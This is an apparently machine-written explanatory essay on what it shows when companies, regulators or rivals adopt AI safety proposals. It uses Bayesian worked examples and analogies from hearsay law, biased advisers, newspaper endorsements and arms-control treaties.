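# Who adopts an AI safety proposal, and what their adoption is evidence of

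## What adoption is, who adopts, and what it could show

An AI safety proposal is a plan for how companies or governments should behave so that advanced AI systems do less damage. One such plan would have companies test each new model, before release, for the ability to help with biological weapons. Another would require companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Since 2023, governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have adopted many such proposals. Advocates often cite adoption as evidence that a proposal is good. The strength of that evidence depends on who adopted the proposal and what they stood to gain or lose.

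The habit is understandable, because people who propose safety measures seldom get to see whether the measures prevent harm. Many of the harms they worry about, such as an amateur starting an epidemic with a chatbot's help, have never happened, and if one never does, nobody can tell whether the measure prevented it. Direct experiments are mostly out of reach too. In a primer on safety rules, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the ideal test of whether a model is dangerous in this way, but the test is too dangerous for anyone to run. It would give capable people with no expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that lacks the model.

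Uptake is much easier to observe, because we can record who adopted a proposal and when. In October 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for frontier developers and asked six companies to publish their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had fifteen researchers grade how closely each policy matched the government's list, with up to two points per practice, and reported totals from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic. These scores measure how much of the list each company had taken up, but they can't show whether the highest-scoring companies will do less harm.

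Governments also draw conclusions from uptake. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, credits earlier efforts with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". Its examples are international processes, meetings and pledges, and it names no harm that any of these averted.

### Adoption and the three kinds of adopter

Adoption means publicly taking up a proposal by signing a pledge, writing it into company policy, or enacting it as law. Praising a proposal in an interview does not count, and neither does following it without publicly committing to it. For example, a developer that has paid for outside tests for years but never promised to do so has not adopted a proposal for outside testing.

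A company can adopt a proposal by promising to write a policy or by publishing one, and it matters which of these people are counting. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Three of them had already released detailed ones, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A later METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had twelve companies with published frameworks and a separate group that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but not yet published anything. A company may also point to another company's policy. When the British government asked Microsoft in 2023 for its policy on scaling up models responsibly, Microsoft pointed to one that OpenAI had not finished writing.

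Adopters also differ in how the proposal affects them. A bound party is the company or state whose own conduct the proposal would restrict, as OpenAI is when it promises to test its own models. A legislator or regulator restricts others, and usually gains power, staff or credit with voters by doing so. When the European Union enacted its AI Act, its officials acquired authority over OpenAI and gave up very little of their own freedom. An opponent or rival has a standing reason to refuse, such as a politician who has campaigned against AI regulation, a competitor of the company that drafted the rule, or a state that distrusts the sponsor. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that France and India got China to sign a joint text that the US and UK declined to sign. For a Western supporter of that text, China is an example of a rival that adopted it.

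One party can hold two of these roles. A state that signs a treaty on military AI with its adversary both binds itself and agrees with a rival. Some signatories hold none of the roles. For example, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four civil-society groups, but the text restricts almost nothing that such groups do. Their support is best read as expert opinion, and its weight depends on how expert they are.

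### Five claims that a signature might support

When a frontier developer signs an AI safety proposal, an observer could draw at least five conclusions and easily shift from one to another without noticing.

1. The proposal reduces risk: if people follow it, less harm results than would have otherwise.
2. The proposal is workable: somebody can carry it out with the staff, tools and money they have or could get.
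3. The adopter is sincere: at the moment of signing, it means to do what it promises.
4. The adopter will comply: it will still follow the rule when the rule becomes inconvenient.
5. The proposal asks little: the adopter would have done most of it anyway.

Advocates care most about whether the proposal reduces risk, and a developer's signature is only indirect evidence of that. The developer's staff have seen test results that outsiders have not, so it is informative if they think a safeguard is needed. But the signature reflects their judgement at best, and they may be wrong about the safeguard or may have signed for unrelated reasons.

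Companies are better placed to judge whether a proposal is workable, since a company that must run the tests has good reason to find out whether it can. The Carnegie Endowment's primer says that one of the main benefits of voluntary adoption is that companies try a rule out, find what breaks, and so give regulators a rule that has already been tested in practice. But until a company has done the work, its signature is evidence only that it expects to be able to do it.

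A company can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it, because it changes its chief executive, falls behind a competitor or runs short of money. It can also rewrite the promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A company that thinks a rule is foolish may still follow it exactly if an inspector who can fine it is watching.

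The claim that the proposal requires little is hard to separate from the others because the same adoption can be evidence for any of them. All six companies in the 2023 review met the British government's practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a hint that the practice was too broad or vague and needed tightening. None of the six met the practice of inviting outsiders to scrutinise the data that go into their models. Uptake is therefore a poor measure of merit, since by that measure the research practice would be the better of the two.

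How demanding an adopter finds a proposal can also depend on what they expect to happen. Many safety rules take effect only once a model acquires some dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents this as a selling point. People who think the ability is imminent can accept the rule expecting serious safeguards soon, and people who think it is decades away can accept it expecting to do little beyond testing. That is a fair argument for the rule as a compromise, but it also means that two adopters of the same rule may hold opposite beliefs about how soon the danger will arrive.

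### The same signature, read twice

In a hypothetical pledge, a developer promises to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to wait for the laboratory's report before releasing the model. Halden, a hypothetical company, is deciding whether to sign.

An observer is unsure whether a laboratory can do such a test in the time a release schedule allows, and whether the pledge would require anything new of Halden, which may already be paying for tests like these. She puts even odds on each. She guesses there is an 80% chance that Halden would sign if the tests are workable and a 40% chance if they are not. She also guesses there is a 90% chance it would sign if the pledge requires nothing new and a 30% chance if it would force a real change.

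Halden signs. The signature was twice as probable if the tests are workable as if they are not, a likelihood ratio of 2 (how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false). Her confidence that the tests are workable rises from one half to two thirds. But the signature was also three times as probable if the pledge asks for nothing new as if it asks for something new, so her confidence that it asks for nothing new rises from one half to three quarters, and she thinks less of the pledge as a restraint.

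She should be somewhat pleased, because an unsigned pledge restrains nobody. Before the news, the chance that Halden would both sign and have to change its conduct was 15%, which is half of 30%. Now it is 25%. The signature therefore makes a change at Halden more likely, but it also shows that the pledge was probably less demanding than she had supposed when she knew only its text. People who announce a signature as good news tend to mention only that it makes change more likely.

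Now suppose a second invented company, Orrin, signs the same pledge. Orrin has never tested a model for anything, and its engineers have complained in public about delays. The pledge plainly places a burden on Orrin that Halden did not take on, so Orrin's signature is stronger evidence of sincerity. But Orrin is less likely to comply, because Halden already has a laboratory under contract, while Orrin has to find one, pay it, and then wait for it with a finished model in hand.

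### What a self-written framework contains

Much of frontier developers' adoption has been through self-written frameworks, which are safety policies that a developer drafts, interprets and can amend by itself. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At the core of each is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place or wait until they are ready.

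The "if" is a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment discusses the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Governments have mostly used a different kind of threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the companies' thresholds with those in the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is easier to measure than ability but is a weaker indicator of danger. The Act set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the order at 10<sup>26</sup>.

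Because the ideal experiment is impossible, companies use substitutes. Volunteers may attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent, or the model may answer questions in chemistry and biology. The simpler tests are deliberately easier than the real task, because a model that fails them would probably fail the real task too. But a model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly, or strong because it had memorised similar questions. Some frameworks therefore leave a margin and call for action when the tests suggest that a threshold is near. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

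The safeguards fall into two groups. The first keeps users from getting dangerous help from the model: training it to refuse, monitoring requests, removing certain knowledge, and paying people to try to break the defences. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training.

The frameworks differ most in how they word the last element, the rule for what happens if safeguards are missing. In the early version that the Carnegie Endowment describes, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's early framework let the company either pause work or add further protocols. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they had a clear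 policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions.

Frameworks also tend to include some plan for oversight and a procedure, again run by the company, for changing the policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among the shared elements.

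### The main adoptions, July 2023 to November 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content.
- September 2023: Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 27 October 2023: six companies published safety policies at the British government's request.
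- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for the largest training runs; Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework.
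- May 2024: sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act entered into force.
- February 2025: dozens of countries signed a joint declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies to sign.
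- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, with effect from January 2027.
- February 2026: Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 29 September 2026: six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
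- 9 November 2026: governments and companies signed the Paris declaration, nine of each on the list at Government.nl.

### Two opposed intuitions

Many people find a list like this reassuring because they think a company's acceptance of a restriction on itself is strong evidence that the restriction is worthwhile. The company knows its own systems better than any outsider does and will have to live with the restriction, so it would have both the motive and the expertise to object if the restriction were pointless. On this view, the Paris signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter because the developers there promised mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. They consider the companies' agreement stronger evidence than that of campaigners, who had reason to want such mechanisms anyway, while the companies did not.

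Others conclude from the same list that companies accept only what does not restrict them, since their lawyers review and negotiate a pledge before anyone signs. The Paris text has developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could honour by carrying on as before. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". His doubt is about compliance and would apply equally to a demanding pledge,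 whereas the objection to the wording is that even full compliance might change nothing.

Both camps assume that companies look after their own interests. They disagree about whether the company expected to lose anything by signing, which is partly a factual question about what it was already doing and had already planned.

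## Agreement against interest, and how far it should move a judgement

A company that signs a proposal despite expecting to lose by it has given agreement against interest. People give this kind of support extra weight in everyday life. If a used-car dealer warns a customer off a car on his own lot, she will probably believe him, although she would have ignored him if he had praised it. He loses a sale by warning her, so he presumably has a reason for it.

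The customer can see that the dealer is losing a sale, but someone who reads about a company's new safety pledge usually can't see what the company is giving up. As a result, the company's agreement can be evidence against the proposal.

### How much one signature should count

In the Halden example, the likelihood ratio for workable tests was 2. The general rule uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

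odds after the news = odds before × (chance of adoption if the proposal works ÷ chance of adoption if it doesn't)

Suppose an observer gives a proposal a 0.60 chance of working, which is odds of 1.5. If a company is three times as likely to adopt the proposal when it works as when it doesn't, its adoption raises the odds to 4.5, or a probability of about 0.82 (4.5 / 5.5).

How far an adoption should move a judgement depends only on how many times more likely the company would be to adopt the proposal if it were useful than if it were useless. Adoption by a company that would adopt 15% of useful proposals and 5% of useless ones is therefore as strong evidence as adoption by one that would adopt 90% and 30%. People who say "even OpenAI signed" are pointing out that the signature was unlikely, but their argument also requires that it would have been a good deal less likely if the proposal were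 useless. If a company signs one pledge in twenty at random, its signature is surprising but is no evidence that the pledge is useful.

### A worked example

Suppose somebody proposes that frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on machines not connected to the internet. An observer is unsure whether this would prevent theft, or whether it would cost a particular firm much, since the firm may already do most of it. For each of the four possible cases, she estimates how likely the firm would be to adopt the proposal and how likely a regulator would be to adopt it as a rule for the firm. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

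| The proposal is | Observer's prior | Chance the firm adopts | Chance the regulator adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| effective, high cost to the firm | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| effective, low cost | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| ineffective, high cost | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| ineffective, low cost | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The firm avoids expensive proposals but is less reluctant if they work. It readily accepts cheap ones, because even a useless pledge earns some goodwill. The regulator doesn't pay the cost, so its choice depends more on whether the proposal works. Before anyone adopts the proposal, the observer's probability that it works is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

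If the firm adopts the proposal, multiplying each prior by the firm's chance of adopting gives 0.045, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.28, which add up to 0.425. The two cases where the proposal is effective make up 0.135 of that, so the probability that it is effective is 0.135 ÷ 0.425, or 0.32. The firm's adoption therefore lowers the observer's probability that the proposal is effective. If the regulator had adopted it instead, the same calculation would give 0.16 ÷ 0.32, and the observer's probability would have risen to 0.50.

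The firm's adoption lowers her estimate that the proposal works because it is evidence that the proposal is cheap for the firm. She began with a 0.5 probability that it was expensive, and the firm's adoption reduces that to 0.13. In her prior, cheap proposals work one time in five and expensive ones three times in five. The regulator's adoption doesn't change her probability that the proposal is expensive.

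Suppose she then learns, perhaps from a former engineer at the firm, that the proposal would be expensive. Her prior that an expensive proposal is effective is 0.60. The firm's adoption raises that to 0.82 and the regulator's to 0.75, so the firm's adoption is now the stronger evidence.

| What the observer knows about cost | Before | After the firm adopts | After the regulator adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
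| nothing | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| it is high | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| it is low | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The firm's adoption counts in favour of the proposal whether the cost is known to be high or low, but it counts against the proposal if the cost is unknown. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

The reversal depends on her assumption that cheap proposals tend to be useless. If cost and effectiveness are instead independent, with the 0.40 chance of effectiveness, the even odds on cost and all the adoption probabilities unchanged, the four priors become 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. The firm's adoption then raises her estimate from 0.40 to 0.48, and the regulator's raises it to 0.52. So two people can read a company's signature differently because they disagree about whether AI safety has many cheap measures that work. Someone who thinks it does, because companies have neglected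 obvious precautions, should raise their estimate of a proposal's effectiveness more when a company signs.

If adoption lowers her estimate, refusal has to raise it, and in the original example the firm's refusal raises it from 0.40 to 0.46. But if she already knows the proposal is expensive, she expects the firm to refuse, so a refusal only lowers her estimate from 0.60 to 0.57.

Voters sometimes respond to information in a similar way. Researchers had noticed that bad news about a candidate can strengthen a supporter's good opinion, and some took this as a sign of irrational, motivated thinking. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) described situations in which rational voters would respond that way too. A voter who moves away from a biased source's message may be drawing a correct inference about the source.

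### What courts infer from a confession

Judges have long had to decide how much to trust people who say things that harm themselves. American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, because the speaker wasn't under oath, the jury couldn't watch them, and nobody could cross-examine them. But *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker is unavailable to testify, a court can admit a statement so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee that advised on the federal rule assumed that people don't say damaging things about themselves without good reason to think them true, in reasoning quoted by a New Jersey Courts report on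 the state's own version.

The U.S. Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted that he was transporting it, and told a federal agent that it belonged to a man named Williamson. He refused to testify, so the agent repeated his story at Williamson's trial, and Williamson was convicted. An appeal court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court set aside that judgment. Justice O'Connor wrote that the exception covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, because a confession doesn't make the statements around it more credible: "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Admitting that he knew about the cocaine hurt Harris, but blaming Williamson may have helped him, since minor participants often get shorter sentences.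 Four of the justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had been caught with the drugs and so lost little by confessing, and because his confession was too mixed up with his attempt to shift the blame.

A company's safety policy often mixes statements that go against its interest with statements that serve it. A developer might accept an expensive duty to test its models and, in the same document, claim that its existing safeguards are adequate. Accepting the duty is some evidence that the developer thinks testing is worthwhile, but it doesn't support the claim about safeguards, which the developer would make in any case.

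According to North Dakota Courts, a federal amendment of December 2024 requires judges assessing a statement against interest in a criminal case to consider any evidence that supports or undermines it. If someone confesses to a crime for which another person is on trial, for example, the judge should consider whether there is evidence that the confessor was near the scene.

In court, the fact that a statement went against the speaker's interest shows only that they believed it. That is usually enough with a confession, because people tend to know whether they committed the crime. A developer that accepts a safeguard is predicting what the safeguard will do, and its prediction can be sincere but wrong.

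### Advisers who lean one way

Political scientists have studied the similar problem of how a leader should use advisers who favour one side. In 1985 Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision maker who receives imperfect advice, and showed that under certain reasonable conditions she should seek out sources that lean the way she already does, even if their advice is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in hearing it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explained why, and applied the idea to three foreign policy decisions. If an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the leader learns that something is badly wrong with it, which she wouldn't have learned from a neutral adviser's objection.

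Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. A project has an unknown value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t. An adviser knows the value. The adviser also has a lean, a, which is positive if the adviser likes such projects and negative if not, and recommends the project whenever its value plus the lean is at least zero. The average value of the projects this adviser recommends is (t − a) ÷ 2.

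Let t be 10. An enthusiast with a lean of +6 recommends 80% of projects, with an average value of 2. A sceptic with a lean of −6 recommends only 20%, with an average value of 8. The enthusiast's rejections are stronger evidence than the sceptic's, because the projects the enthusiast rejects have an average value of −8, and those the sceptic rejects average −2. An adviser with a lean below −10 rejects everything, so nobody learns anything from their advice.

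A frontier developer judging a restriction on itself resembles the sceptic, so its approval should be strong evidence under this model's assumptions that the listener knows exactly how far the adviser leans and the adviser knows exactly what the project is worth. The observer in the worked example didn't know how much the proposal would cost the firm, so she couldn't tell whether she was listening to a sceptic. That is why the approval misled her, and why learning the cost restored its value as evidence.

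Letterie and Swank also found that a policy maker who wants to learn about a project should consult an adviser who shares her leanings, but if she needs to win over a sceptical parliament, she has a reason to choose one closer to parliament's view. A minister who quotes technology companies in support of a new AI rule may likewise have chosen them because legislators who dislike regulation will listen to them.

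Under strict enough assumptions, an endorsement against interest is proof. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) models sources that report the truth if they know it and otherwise report whatever they prefer. If a source that prefers blue says "red", it must know that the answer is red. This would apply to AI companies only if they accepted a restriction only when they knew it was needed, and never to improve their public image.

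Montanari and Nunnari also ran an experiment in which 201 people in the United States had to guess the colour of a ball and could first consult one of two experts. In one version the ball had an 80% chance of being blue. The more reliable expert always said "red" if the ball was red, but also said "red" 30% of the time if it was blue. Even after he said "red", the ball was still slightly more likely to be blue, so consulting him could never improve a guess. Participants chose him in about three quarters of their decisions anyway. Montanari and Nunnari concluded that people tend to pick the more reliable source and neglect how likely the answer was beforehand. People who hear that a well-informed company has backed a proposal can make the same mistake. If the proposal had a 5% chance of working, an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that only to about 14%.

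### Newspapers that endorse the other side

American newspapers often endorse a presidential candidate, and many have a well-known political leaning, so researchers can measure how people respond to unexpected support. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 elections that asked hundreds of people a day how they intended to vote and which newspaper they read most. They matched the answers to the date of each newspaper's endorsement to compare readers interviewed before and after it. Their sample had 32,014 people, 12% of whom were interviewed after the endorsement.

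In Knight and Chiang's model, a newspaper has imperfect information about which candidate is better, and it endorses the Democrat if that information clears a bar. The bar is lower for a left-leaning newspaper than for a right-leaning one. Readers know each newspaper's bar, so they learn more from an endorsement that cleared a high one. Knight and Chiang estimated each newspaper's bar from its readers' preferences and its ownership. They estimated a 90% chance that the *New York Times* would endorse Al Gore in 2000 and a 17% chance that the *Dallas Morning News* would.

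Two newspapers that endorsed the candidate the model predicted each persuaded less than 1% of their readers to switch, according to Knight and Chiang's estimates in *The Review of Economic Studies*. Less predictable endorsements persuaded more readers. The *Denver Post* had a 35% chance of endorsing Gore and did so, which persuaded 3.1% of its readers to switch. The *Chicago Sun-Times* was more likely to endorse Gore but chose George W. Bush, and persuaded 2.7%.

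Knight and Chiang calculated each newspaper's figure by multiplying one estimated effect by that newspaper's credibility score, rather than measuring each newspaper separately, so surprising endorsements will always get larger effects. The better evidence comes from comparing ways of counting endorsements. The effect was small and statistically insignificant when they counted every endorsement equally, but significant when they gave more weight to more credible endorsements. When they included both measures, only the weighted one mattered. Some of their checks weakened the result, though. It was less certain once they allowed each newspaper's readers to have their own trend over the campaign, and it was no longer significant when they estimated the newspapers' leanings from everyone in the local market instead of from actual readers.

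The study of persuasion suggests that readers discount predictable endorsements, but it can't show whether the surprising ones were right, since nobody has a measure of how good a president Gore would have been. Similarly, if legislators take a safety bill more seriously because a frontier developer supports it, that is evidence of how legislators respond to endorsements and doesn't show whether the bill is good.

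Later research also complicates the idea that surprise makes an endorsement persuasive. *Surprise me if you can* (Casas, Fawaz and Trindade, 2014) studied newspaper endorsements in the 2008 and 2012 elections, using daily prices on Intrade, a website where people bet on who would win. Endorsements that broke with a newspaper's own history affected the betting, but endorsements of a candidate whose party didn't match the language of the newspaper's coverage had no effect. The *Chicago Tribune* had historically endorsed Republicans, but its language was closer to that of Democrats in Congress, so Casas and colleagues predicted a large effect from its 2008 endorsement of Barack Obama. In the version published in 2016, endorsements that were both surprising and consistent with the newspaper's leaning had the largest effect.

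This fits poorly with the simple version of the argument, because an endorsement that contradicts everything else a newspaper prints looks like the clearest case of agreement against interest. Perhaps bettors treated it as an aberration. Observers might react similarly to an AI company that signs a pledge while its lobbyists fight a bill with the same contents, and it would be reasonable for them to give more weight to the lobbying.

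### Four premises

The argument from agreement against interest needs four things to be true of the adopter:

1. It bears a real cost.
2. It knows whether the proposal works.
3. It has no hidden gain from the proposal.
4. It was free to refuse.

The worked example shows how much each one matters. When the proposal required a lot of the firm, its adoption raised the observer's estimate from 0.60 to 0.82. If the proposal actually requires little beyond what the firm already does, the bottom row of the table applies, where adoption moves her estimate from 0.20 to 0.24. If the firm has no idea whether the proposal works, it is equally likely to adopt a proposal that works and one that doesn't, so her estimate stays at 0.60.

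A hidden gain can weaken the evidence nearly as much. Suppose the rule would hurt a competitor more than it hurts the firm, so the firm would adopt it 60% of the time if it works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Its adoption then raises her estimate only to 0.64. If the firm is signing to avoid a harsher law, and would do so 95% of the time if the proposal works and 90% of the time if it doesn't, her estimate rises only to 0.61. In both cases the firm still pays the full cost of the rule, so an observer who checked only the cost would badly overestimate how much the adoption shows.

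The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and leading academic researchers signed it in May 2023. Executives rarely say in public that their industry might cause human extinction, and the statement is often treated as an admission against interest. But it didn't require the signatories to do anything, so it could harm only their companies' reputations, and even that harm is disputed, since a warning that a product is immensely powerful may also attract investors. The executives were free to refuse and knew a lot about their own systems, so their signatures are reasonable evidence that they took the risk seriously, but weak evidence that any particular policy would reduce it.

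### Do developers know whether a safeguard works?

The premise that the adopter knows whether the proposal works gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because frontier developers obviously know more about their models than anyone else. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguished between a source's expertise, which is how closely its reports track the truth, and its bias, which is how far its reports lean in one direction. A Republican may be biased about a Democratic candidate, while an untrained student may have no bias about a patient's illness but still diagnose it poorly. Agreement against interest only helps with bias. If a medical student reluctantly concludes that he is ill, we can be confident that he means it, but his reluctance doesn't make him better at diagnosis.

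Developers know some of the relevant facts well, such as how often their testers get past a model's refusals, who can access its weights, and how many weeks a testing requirement would add to a release. If the proposal is to keep the weights on isolated machines, they can test it by hiring people to try to break in. Adoption after such a test deserves to be taken seriously.

Developers know much less about what happens outside the company than inside it. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about making pathogens can measure how often it refuses in tests. Whether this prevents an attack depends on whether the tests resemble a real attempt to make a weapon, whether determined people find ways around the refusals after release, and whether they can use another company's model instead. Nobody, including the developer, can run the experiment that would settle this. Developers are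 sometimes unsure even about what their models can do, as some admitted in 2025, so they can't always know whether a safeguard has made a model safe.

A developer deserves more trust on proposals whose results it can observe in its own offices. If it accepts a rule about who may handle its model weights, its engineers have probably seen what goes wrong without one. If it accepts a rule about which members of the public may use a model for biology, it is guessing about strangers, as its critics are. A promise to build a way of shutting down a model falls in between, because the developer can test the mechanism on its current models but not yet on a future model that is much better at getting around restrictions.

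A developer's inability to tell good proposals from bad also does more harm when the observer doesn't know the cost. With the original priors, if the firm adopts 10% of expensive proposals and 80% of cheap ones, whether or not they work, its adoption lowers her estimate from 0.40 to 0.24. This is because adoption is now evidence only that the proposal is cheap. The drop is smaller when the firm can tell good proposals from bad.

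Governments face the same trade-off when they decide whom to consult. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a friendly adviser who shares her aims, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader can do better by dropping the friendly one, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she does better to consult only the friendly adviser. A government choosing between its own technical staff and a frontier developer is in a similar position, so the developer's greater expertise doesn't settle whom the government should consult.

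### Is this a genetic fallacy?

Some people object that judging a proposal by who adopts it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. On this view, whether OpenAI likes a proposal to isolate model weights makes no difference to whether the proposal would prevent theft.

Critics sometimes raise this objection about AI risk itself, dismissing executives' warnings as marketing. If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a book on the dangers of AI, replies in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that the executives' motives don't bear on how smart machines would behave. It advises people to study the technology instead of the companies' press releases, and adds that researchers with no commercial interest were giving the same warnings years before the companies existed.

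That reply is right about arguments. If a developer explains why isolated machines would prevent theft, anyone with the relevant knowledge can check the explanation, which is as good or bad as it would be coming from a campaigner. But a signature is testimony without an explanation, and its value depends on what the signatory knows and wants. It is therefore no more a fallacy to ask about the signatory's interests than it is for a court to ask whether a witness was paid.

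The objection is also right that the source matters much less once there is good direct evidence. Suppose the observer, who gives an expensive proposal a 0.60 chance of working, sees the results of an independent trial in which professional intruders tried to steal the weights. She thinks the results were twenty times more likely if the proposal works than if it doesn't, so her estimate rises to about 0.97. Learning that the firm has adopted the proposal, with the same likelihood ratio of 3 as before, then raises her estimate by only two percentage points, to 0.99. Without the trial, it would have risen by 22 points. Even the two-point rise may be too much, because if the firm adopted the proposal after seeing the same trial, she would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

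Direct evidence about how much a proposal demands helps in the same way. In the worked example, the firm's adoption lowered her estimate only because she lacked that evidence. If she reads the text and compares it with what the firm was already doing, she can learn nothing more about the demands from the signature, so she no longer has a reason to distrust the proposal because companies like it. People who reject a rule because OpenAI supports it, without checking what the rule requires, are making the mistake that the objection describes.

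For most AI safety proposals, though, nobody has run a trial like that, so observers must rely on the testimony of people who may know more. Often the developers haven't been able to run one either. When a developer can run a good test, it can often publish the results, which would be more useful than its signature. Its agreement is worth most when it has run a good test but can't safely publish the details, such as when its security team has found a way to steal the weights.

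## Rules accepted because they demand little

Adopting a rule often demands little of the adopter, because adopters usually choose which rules to accept and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. Political scientists studied this problem in the 1990s using treaties, which have a much longer record than AI pledges.

### Compliance and the school orchestra

By the early 1990s, scholars of international law had found that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, even though other states rarely punish violations. Some concluded that punishment is unnecessary, and that states break treaties mainly because the wording is unclear or they lack the money or staff to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed these conclusions.

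They imagined a school board member who has cut music budgets and wants to show that this did no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that kept its budget. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, and she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

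States choose treaties in much the same way, since governments seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. High compliance could mean that states keep whatever they sign, or that they sign only what is easy to keep. To tell these apart, we need to know a treaty's depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The depth of a pollution treaty, for example, is the difference between the pollution it allows and the pollution there would have been with no treaty. Nobody can observe the second amount, so Downs and his co-authors suggested estimating it from the pollution level when states signed, or from the trend in the years before.

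They also gave a reason to expect shallow treaties where enforcement is weak. In their model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Each country complies only because the other threatens to put its tariffs back up. In their example, threatening to do so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to do so forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So if everybody complies with a treaty without any threat of punishment, it probably requires very little.

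Downs and colleagues found arms control agreements that demanded little of the states that accepted them. A 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the Americans weren't building any and the Soviets were allowed to finish those they had started. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. In environmental policy, states made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before ratifying the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts.

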